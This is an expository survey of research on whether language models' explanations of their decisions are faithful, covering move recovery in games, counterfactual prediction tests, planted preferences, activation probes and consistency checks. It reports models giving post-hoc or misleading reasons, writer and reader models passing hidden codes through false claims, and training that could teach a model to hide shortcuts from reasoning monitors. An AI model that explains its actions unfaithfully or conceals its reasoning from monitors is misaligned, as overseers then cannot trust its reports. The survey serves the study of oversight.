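Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found subtler codes of this kind in artificial data where the truth was known. A writer model described another model's internal state, and a reader model tried to reconstruct that state from the description. In all five standard training runs, the pair came to rely on false claims. An independent reader exposed the codes. The share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% with the original reader to 8–23% with the new one, while true claims kept their effect. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*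 (2026) adds a similar safeguard in text-based games, using a second reader that the writer was not trained with.

### Does recovery show that an explanation is faithful?

Parfenova reasons that if an explanation faithfully conveys what mattered to a decision, a reader should be able to recover the move from it. She calls recovery a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not direct evidence of the model's reasoning. Even as a proxy, it can be misleading, as in the case of Nim.

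Suppose one model follows the even-total rule, chooses at random when several moves qualify, and says so. Five moves qualify from piles of 3, 4 and 5, so a reader who knows only the rule will name the model's move 20% of the time. Another model recalls the winning move and adds the binary-sum argument afterwards. Only one move makes the binary sum zero, so a competent reader will name it every time, and the unfaithful explanation will score higher than the faithful one.

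The playing test is even further from measuring faithfulness. Even a perfect score would show only that the description conveyed Stockfish's moves, not why Stockfish chose them. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense, for a description that preserves the engine's strategy.

A text can also identify a choice without explaining it. In the puzzle where Black's only legal capture is to take the rook with the king, "play the only capture" identifies the move but gives no reason for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this argument about methods that turn a model's internal state into text and judge the text by whether a reader model can reconstruct that internal state. If a model has just worked out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the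 first phrase gives any information about how the model reached its answer.

These methods allow a stricter test of the idea than chess does, because researchers can measure exactly how much of the original state the reader recovers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the version that Dingeto examined. They acknowledge that its training goal does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the state it describes. To keep the text readable, they first train the writer on ordinary summaries and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

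An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those summaries with deliberately false ones. A language model judged 99.3% of the trained writer's claims implausible, yet the reader recovered 68% of the variation in the internal states, compared with 70% with normal summaries. The false texts still tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reader needs. Even so, a reader can do nearly as well on this test when the text is almost entirely wrong.

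Dingeto found the same weakness in a published writer and reader by changing one claim at a time. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the specific claims noticeably affected them. This is a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the text made the reconstructions only slightly worse, while masking its content words ruined them, so the reader seems to have relied on the text's general subject.

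Graders could use the same check on strategic explanations by changing one reason in a masked explanation, for example from a safe king to an exposed one, and seeing whether the reader names a different move. If the answer stays the same whichever reason they change, the reader was relying on something else in the text or on the position itself. If the answer changes, the reader used that reason, though the model that chose the move may not have.

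## Whether the explanation predicts what the model does next

A grader can also keep the explanation fixed, change the situation, and check whether the model's new decision fits the explanation. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as its reason. If the explanation is accurate, the model should approve a similar applicant with a high income, and changing the postcode should make no difference. Anyone who can run the model again can check this. The test measures faithfulness, not correctness, so an accurate report of a bad rule should pass.

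### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this test to explanations in ordinary prose, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They call the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. In their simplest example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are right.

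They score two things:

- **Precision** is the share of changed questions on which the model gives the answer that a reader inferred from the explanation. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of them, its precision is 0.75. Questions that the explanation doesn't bear on are left out.
- **Generality** is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation does bear on. "Rooks belong on open files" has implications for more varied positions than "this rook belongs on this file".

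On yes-or-no factual questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The measure detects explanations unrelated to the model's view. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had rejected.

Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.02) with plausibility, which people judged by rating how convincing each explanation was. Two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.38 to 0.39, so disagreement between raters does not account for the result. Each precision score came from at most ten questions, which would weaken any correlation, but probably not to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations better at predicting behaviour.

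A reader might have guessed most of the answers without the explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had readers predict answers to the same kind of question with and without the explanation. Explanations helped both people and reader models. The average gain was about 0.31 for a weaker reader model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without them.

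Plans and advice have no yes-or-no answer to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to long outputs. Each explanation is split into small units, which are then checked to see how many appear in the model's output for a changed input. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Strategic advice is more like the medical task, since it depends on the details of the case and outside knowledge.

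### Measuring what the explanation adds

The largest test of this kind is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The model under test, called the reference model, answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it might predict whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, here a second patient whose record differs in one or two features.
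3. A reader model sees the first patient, the reference model's answer and the second patient, and predicts the reference model's answer for the second patient.
4. The reader model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The reference model answers for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The second patient comes from the same dataset as the first. Earlier tests used a program or a language model to edit the question, which can produce impossible cases. One edit created a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

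The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the readers' errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made readers' predictions worse.

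The researchers tested 18 reference models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five reader models. Six of the seven datasets were tables of patients, employees, bank customers and the like, and the seventh consisted of traffic dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. GPT-5.2 scored 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, though newer models have since replaced both.

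The averages include cases where all five readers were wrong despite having the explanation, about 5% to 15% of the total depending on the reference model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the readers may have been wrong without them too.

One of these cases involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it kills four men, and if it swerves, it kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a rule against intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated rule predicts only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women would predict both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much the same way. But each model answered each version only once, and a model that chose at random would also have switched half the time.

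Random variation explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly and worked out how well a reader could do by always predicting each model's most common answer. That reader's normalised gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 36% and 35% from the models' explanations.

### Wordiness and skill

A long explanation can look more faithful because it mentions more. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) inserted random words into questions and checked whether each word changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. An older version of this test counts only how many influential words an explanation mentions, so a model could get full marks by repeating the question. The paper instead used the correlation between a word's influence on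 the answer and its mention in the explanation, which gives no credit for mentioning everything.

Even so, differences in explanation length made the 62 models hard to compare. Half had been trained to follow instructions, while the rest had no such training and imitated explanations written by people. Where those human explanations were short, the imitating models mentioned fewer of the words that mattered, but also fewer that didn't. The instruction-trained models showed the same trade-off when asked to be concise or comprehensive. Similarly, a chess commentator who lists every feature of a position will name the decisive one along with many that made no difference.

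In the normalised-gain test, the explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped readers more than the models' reasoning traces did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722.

Larger models scored higher in the word-insertion test, but they were also better at the tasks, and Siegel and colleagues point out that the two may be connected. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will probably use it, and the textbook explanation will describe what the model did. The model would then appear faithful even if it had only learned what good explanations look like. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on problems with several ways to reach the answer. Many strategic decisions are like this, since two strong players can choose the same move for different reasons.

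### From prediction to faithfulness

The argument that predictive explanations are faithful can be set out in five steps:

1. If a stated reason drove a decision, changing what it refers to should change the decision, and most other changes should not.
2. A reader who understands the explanation can tell which changes matter.
3. Readers should therefore predict a model better with a faithful explanation than without one.
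4. Readers do predict models better with their explanations.
5. The explanations are therefore faithful, at least to some degree.

An explanation can fail a test that removes the cited reason and checks whether the model changes its move, even if that reason was part of why the model chose the move. For example, a chess move may both win a rook and prevent checkmate. If the model cites the rook and the grader removes it from the board, the model will still play the move to avoid checkmate.

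Better prediction is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if an unfaithful explanation would have helped less, and there are several ways an unfaithful one might help just as much.

**An explanation can predict a model's decisions without naming their cause.** The Nim player that recalls its moves from a memorised table, then gives the binary-sum rule as its explanation, is one example. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* responds by treating an explanation as a simple model of a complicated one, and judging it by how well it matches the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. By that standard, the Nim explanation is faithful. The standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what the model will do in similar positions, but it is not enough for someone who relies on the model in positions the table doesn't cover, where the explanation will suddenly stop predicting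 its moves.

Changing the right part of a prompt can show that a model's explanation names the wrong cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a small Qwen model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only four of 30 attempts. A grader who changed only the other titles would probably have found that the explanation predicted the model's choices.

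**Any sensible explanation might help.** Models resemble each other, so a description of how a typical model decides will predict what most of them do. The readers that Poché and colleagues tested often predicted well without explanations, which is a sign of this. The model under test got half of the examples wrong, so a reader that always gave the right answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. Readers that matched it 70% of the time must have shared at least 40% of its errors.

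Mayne and colleagues answer this objection with an experiment. They replaced each explanation with one written by a different model, which came from another family but had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation were enough, the replacement should predict the original model's behavior equally well.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Share of gain kept |
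|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than another model's, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. The researchers take this as evidence that models know something about their own decisions that an outsider cannot see. They say this knowledge could come from looking inward or from facts about themselves that the models picked up in training. But the last column also supports the objection, because about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no part in the decision. Self-knowledge adds roughly one percentage point to reader accuracy.

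Much of the benefit also seems to come from correcting the readers' frequent mistake of predicting that the reference model would change its answer when it didn't. Without an explanation, the reader gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut that to 18%. It improved by 17 points on unchanged answers but only 11 points overall, so it must have improved less on answers that did change. If fewer than about 37% of the answers changed, explanations made it worse at predicting changes. The other four readers also improved more on unchanged answers than overall. A useful control would replace the explanation with "small differences rarely change this model's answer" and measure how much of the gain remains.

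Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained two models on identical data about how one of them reacts to changes in its prompt. The model described in the data predicted its own reactions no better than the other model did. Both results can be right, because this experiment tested trained predictions rather than spontaneous explanations. But an advantage as small as the one in the earlier result may not carry over to other tasks.

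**The choice of changes to a question can determine the score.** Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and Hong and Roth found that explanations helped their two reader models most on different kinds of changed question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the average gain ranged from 6% on the traffic dilemmas to 43% on a diabetes dataset. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made readers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

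The researchers defend their changes as realistic, small and varied, and point out that the gain shrank but stayed positive when they allowed up to five features to differ. They also tested questions about social stereotypes, with changes written by a language model. On these, Qwen3-32B scored 9% and Gemma 3 27B scored 3%, compared with about 35% for each in the main test. The evidence that explanations help at all is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

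Explanations of more unusual behaviour may not help readers predict it at all. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected responses to open-ended prompts, such as a model misreading a short piece of code, and tested which edits to the prompt removed them. The models' own explanations helped neither weak nor strong readers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

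Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that helped a reader predict their answers to changed versions of a question. The reader's score rose by about 35 points when the change removed a planted hint, but by only about two points for more general changes. For the general changes, they kept only questions on which the reader and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the reader could not succeed just by solving the problem.

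### A version for games

Nobody seems to have published this test for a game. The closest is Parfenova's move recovery, in which a reader names the move in the same position rather than predicting what the model will do in a different one.

Games would suit the test well because a grader can make small, legal changes and knows the best move in each new position. In Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, a model might take 2 from the pile of 3 and give the binary-sum rule as its reason. The grader then changes the piles to 2, 4 and 5. The only move that now makes the binary sum zero is taking 1 from the pile of 2, so a reader who trusts the explanation will predict that move. If the model actually chooses at random among the six moves that leave an even total, the reader will be right one time in six.

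A model with a memorised table would still pass. Testing with larger piles or one of the disguised versions of Nim would help to detect this, because the rule still applies there but the table may not.

In chess, the grader could take changed positions from real games and give the reader a short list of moves to choose from. Several features of the studies above would make the result easier to interpret:

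- The reader predicts with only the original move, with the model's own explanation, and with another model's explanation of the same move.
- Some changes remove the stated reason and others leave it in place, with equal numbers of each.
- The test favours positions where the stated reason points to a move that the engine rejects.
- The model plays each changed position many times, since a single move may be chance.

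The grader should change the opponent as well as the board. In the three-card poker game, DeepSeek-V3.1's explanation for calling was that the chance of a bluff was one half. If that estimate drove the decision, the model should fold once the grader tells it that this opponent bets only with the best card. Similarly, if a model's explanation of a price cut relies on a rival's reaction, the grader could describe a rival that never responds to price cuts and see whether the model still recommends one. The grader can do this without knowing whether the price cut was a good idea.

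## Checking an explanation against known causes of the decision

A Nim player that recalls its moves from a memorised table can pass a prediction test and still give the wrong reason for a move. To catch the error, a grader has to know the real cause of the decision. Researchers can plant a cause through training and ask the model about it, or look for one inside the model and compare it with the model's explanation.

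### Planting the cause

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 characters with one kind of decision each, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight *w* between −100 and +100, and the character picked the option with the higher score:

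> score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 54 − 32 = 22, and one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26. Macbeth chooses the second because its floor area is smaller. An explanation that praised its ceilings would sound reasonable but give the wrong reason.

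The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. They then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations that contained no earlier choices, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

Random weights give graders a nearly exact reference for faithfulness, because a model can't report them correctly by describing what most people like. The learned weights matched the planted ones imperfectly, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so the researchers compared the reports with the learned weights. Those weights are estimates from only 50 choices per character, and they describe how the model chooses, not the computation behind the choice.

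| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, without planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used. Training on accurate reports raised that to about 55%, even though the researchers tested the model on characters whose weights were not in the training data. Some of the gain may come from learning what an answer should look like, because about half of the planted weights are negative and a model that has seen no correct reports may rarely state a preference for low ceilings.

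Planted preferences might be easier to report than ones a model picked up in ordinary training. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make choices for 100 new characters with no planted weights, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The reports were only slightly less accurate than those about planted weights. But this accuracy is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could produce both the choice and the report, and an outsider guessing what Jean Valjean would want might do as well.

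The format of the test is a bigger concern than where the preferences came from. The prompt lists five attributes, and the model only has to assign a number to each. A model asked to explain a strategy gets no such list, and the real cause may be something no list would include, such as the order of the options in the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues say they tested what models can report when asked, not what they mention unprompted.

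They also don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences. This doesn't affect whether a given report is true, but it makes it harder to know whether reports about other kinds of decision would be equally accurate.

The same design would work for a game. A researcher could train a model on Nim moves that follow the even-total rule, check on new positions that it had learned the rule, and then ask why it took 2 from the pile of 3. If the model cited the binary sum, the grader would know that the explanation was correct but unfaithful.

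### Reading a belief from a model's activations

Most decisions have no planted cause. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore measured what information a model held when it chose an action. They studied games in which each player has to infer something hidden, such as how often the opponent plays each action in a repeated two-action game, or the opponent's card in a simple form of poker. Another was The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word, and everyone gives a one-word clue and then votes on who doesn't know it.

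As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates the hidden fact from those numbers:

> estimated probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

The activations are *h*, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the researchers fit using games where they know the hidden fact. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. They took the activations at the last point before the model named its action, and tested the probe on games not used to fit it. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. To get a verbal belief, they gave the model the same game history and asked it for the hidden fact.

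The researchers compared the two on five quantities, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. Internal beliefs were more accurate on four of them. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. The overall pattern was the same when they presented the repeated game as a chief executive's choice between business strategies.

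A probe could in principle compute the hidden fact itself from the game history stored in the activations. To check, the researchers fitted an equally simple formula directly to the history and payoffs. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which is close to simple counting. But it was no better than chance at two harder inferences, and the probe did better on both. Llama, the model they used for this check, must therefore have computed part of those inferences itself.

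The comparison with verbal beliefs still gives the probe an advantage. The researchers fitted it on as many as 2,600 games with known answers, while the models were given no such examples and had to answer in a single line. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. Their makers don't release their activations, so outside researchers couldn't check whether a probe would have done better.

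An inaccurate verbal belief can also be faithful. Suppose a probe reads a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, but the model's stated estimate is 50% and it chooses its action based on that estimate. The verbal belief is then less accurate than the probed one, but faithful. Sobotka and colleagues warn against using their comparison to decide which belief drives the action.

### Did the model use the belief?

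A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers changed the model's activations in the direction the probe associates with a particular belief, for example that the opponent holds a high card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the belief was true. In the repeated games, the choices moved this way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss-20b's choices did so at about the chance rate. So the beliefs the probe detects have some influence on the model's choices, but the effect is weak and doesn't appear in every game.

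A model can also play well without a belief that seems necessary. In one version of the repeated game, the opponent was one of two types, and working out which required comparing their payoffs. The probe identified the type least accurately in this version, but Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have worked directly from the opponent's past actions. If so, an explanation that began "because the opponent is the first type" could be correct about the opponent without describing how Llama chose.

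Sobotka and colleagues reply that they want to measure the model's failure to use information it has. Every later part of the network starts with the same kind of weighted sum that the probe uses, so it could easily use the information. This is a good reply if the question is why models play badly, but it doesn't help someone grading an explanation, because information that the model ignored cannot be the reason for its choice.

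Choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 two-action games. For Llama, acting on the decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

The 95% figure includes games in which a model usually chose the better action but would have earned more by always choosing it. Suppose action A pays 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B pays 3 and 5 in the same cases. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, action A is worth 4.8 on average and action B 3.6. A model that chooses A with probability 0.8 earns an average of 4.56. Always choosing A would earn 0.24 more, so this game counts towards the 95%. Still, the average loss was large. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play.

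Part of that loss was unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games, including the sample prompt they print, one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the wrong action in such a game has misread the payoffs. Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B. A strategic explanation would probably not mention the letter, even though it helped cause the choice.

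The gap is smaller for a newer model. GPT-5.4 mini would have improved its payoff by acting on its verbal beliefs in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. The 95% figure may not apply to current models or to decisions with more actions.

Putting the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a good deal, but the models didn't consistently earn more. Written beliefs can therefore affect a decision more than internal ones do without improving the decision.

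### The search in the text and the search behind the move

Explanations of moves usually describe looking ahead, as in "if I go here, you go there, and then I win." *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the lookahead that models write down determines their moves. The test used four-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board. This game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

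Full reasoning was available for 14 of the 27 models that played. GPT-5 converted each of the 9,696 pieces of reasoning from these models into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned. The researchers then compared formulas for predicting the model's move from its tree. One formula scores the positions at the ends of all the written lines and works backward, assuming best play by both sides. Another scores only the position right after each candidate move.

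The second formula, which ignored the deeper moves, predicted better than the full-tree formula for every model the researchers analysed. When only one of the two was right, it was the second formula on 1,236 turns and the full-tree formula on 512. They also tried a formula with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model.

This alone doesn't prove that the models ignored their lookahead. The full-tree formula assumes best play among the replies in the text, so it can fail if the text leaves out an important reply. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on three of the models. They deleted parts of each model's reasoning, gave the rest back to the model, and recorded how often it changed its move. The ranges cover the three models.

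| Text deleted | Moves changed, text about the chosen move | Moves changed, text about a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and everything about the move | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and deeper lookahead, keeping text about the first step | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision only, with the lookahead restored | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move often changes the decision, so the reasoning does influence it. But nearly all of that influence comes from text about the move's immediate effect. Restoring the deeper lookahead made the models keep their move at most 2.1 percentage points more often.

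The deletions may understate how much lookahead matters, because a paragraph about the first step can contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead, such as "this stops the threat on the diagonal". Deleting the deeper analysis would then leave its result in place. The experiment also covers only one game, and the finding might not hold for models trained more heavily on planning.

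Graders may accept an explanation that matches a model's written reasoning but not the cause of its move. Suppose a model explains a move by describing three steps of play that end in a win. The same steps appear in its reasoning, and an engine confirms that they are sound. The explanation passes both checks, but the model might have made the same move without considering the second and third steps.

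### Rewarding the stated reason

If developers can grade explanations, an obvious next step is to train models to get better grades, but this training could change what a model writes without changing what it does. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the text couldn't tell which had happened.

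The same problem can arise whenever a reward depends on the content of a text and the grader cannot see what caused the decision. If a grader rewards chess explanations that cite sound principles, the model can earn the reward by citing one for a move it chose for another reason. Its grade would then rise as its explanations became less faithful, and anyone using those explanations to oversee the model would be misled.

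In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's statement that it avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, because it wants the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring. Google still uses the monitors to find problems it can fix elsewhere, such as weaknesses in its training environments. Developers could treat explanation grades the same way. If a model explains its trades by pointing to a bug in the market simulator, developers can fix the bug without penalising the model for mentioning it.

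Rewarding explanations is safer when the developer knows what caused the decision. In the experiment with planted weights, models trained on accurate reports for half of the characters also gave more accurate reports for the other half. A report could match the training examples only by giving the right weights, so persuasive wording did not help. Hase and Potts likewise got much larger gains with planted hints than with general changes to a question.

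However, training didn't penalise Macbeth's preference for small condos, so it gave the models no incentive to conceal it. A better test would plant a motive that training also discourages, such as favouring one supplier, and check whether the model still reports it. Developers would also need to leave some planted causes out of any training on reporting causes, since a model trained to report a particular cause may do so accurately and still omit others.

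## Consistency checks when there is no answer key

When a model explains why a company should merge with a rival, a grader usually has no solution, engine or planted cause to compare the explanation with. A consistency check needs none of these, because it compares the model's statements and actions only with each other. If a model forecasts in one conversation that the merger will raise profits and in another that it will lower them, at least one forecast is wrong.

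### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain the logic of these checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The true answers to some questions must be related in a particular way. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If a set of answers breaks the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Answers that satisfy the relation can still all be wrong.

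Take a model that always chooses Nim moves by the even-total rule and always reports the rule.

| Check | What the grader compares | Result for the even-total player |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent situations | Answers about one position, with the piles reordered or the game disguised | Passes |
| Related questions | Answers that logic or the rules of the game connect | Passes some, fails others |
| Reasons and conclusion | The stated reasons and the recommended move | Passes |
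| Conclusion and action | The recommended move and the move played | Passes |
| Repeated explanations | The reasons given each time for the same position | Passes |

To catch this player, a grader has to ask the right pair of questions. Suppose the piles are 3, 4 and 5, and the model takes 2 from the pile of 4. It explains that this wins because the remaining total, 10, is even. The grader then asks for the opponent's best reply. Using the same rule, the model says that taking 2 from the pile of 5 wins because it leaves 8. The two players can't both be winning, so even a grader who doesn't know about binary sums can tell that at least one claim is false (in fact, both are).

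Even that question would miss some errors. A model might wrongly treat the player who takes the last object as the loser, but otherwise solve the game perfectly. Its verdicts would all be consistent with each other, but with three piles of one object each, it would predict a loss for the player to move, who actually wins.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with chess engines. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its rating shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move, or when White and Black swap positions.

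| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The rates in the top row are high partly because the researchers took the largest change over seven rotations and reflections. Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of check on some positions.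 A grader who relies on an engine's evaluation can therefore run the same checks on the engine first.

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts from two OpenAI models that were current in 2023. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
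| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks like this one may keep exposing errors as models improve. But they took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a strong violation, whereas the check on an event and its opposite required a gap of 0.2. That choice explains some of the difference between the rows.

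Newer models still give inconsistent answers, though the inconsistencies are often small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of bets that would profit from a model's forecasts whatever happened. For gpt-oss-120b's stock forecasts, such bets earned at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 of 100 cases and at least 1% in 6.

A worse criminal record should never help a suspect, so one legal check compared GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions for 1,560 suspects with its decisions for altered versions of them with better or worse records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. Another model predicted whether court cases involved human rights violations. When Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact in each case that this model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

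These checks apply to verdicts. A model could pass them while giving a nonsensical reason for every answer, so checking explanations also requires examining their text.

### When the reasons change to suit the answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 advanced models of the time and one model without instruction training. Only the order of comparison changed within each pair. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

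Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first version in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina. It also answered no to the reversed version in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, it dropped the argument about hemispheres and claimed that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A grader might accept either argument on its own, but the model couldn't have reached both answers by applying the same standard to both questions.

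Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if at least 15 of 20 answers were the same and the model leaned the same way on similar questions. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In some flagged pairs, the model changed its facts instead of its argument, for example by giving a film two different release dates.

That doesn't prove the model invented its reasons after choosing its answer. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. The researchers think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to reason. They still describe consistency between reasoning and answers as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

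A grader who doesn't know which of two plans is better could still use the same design on strategic advice, by asking whether plan A is better than plan B and, separately, whether B is better than A. If the model favours whichever plan comes first, the grader can compare the two explanations to see what changed. For instance, the model might favour A for its long-term growth in one answer and B for its lower short-term risk in the other.

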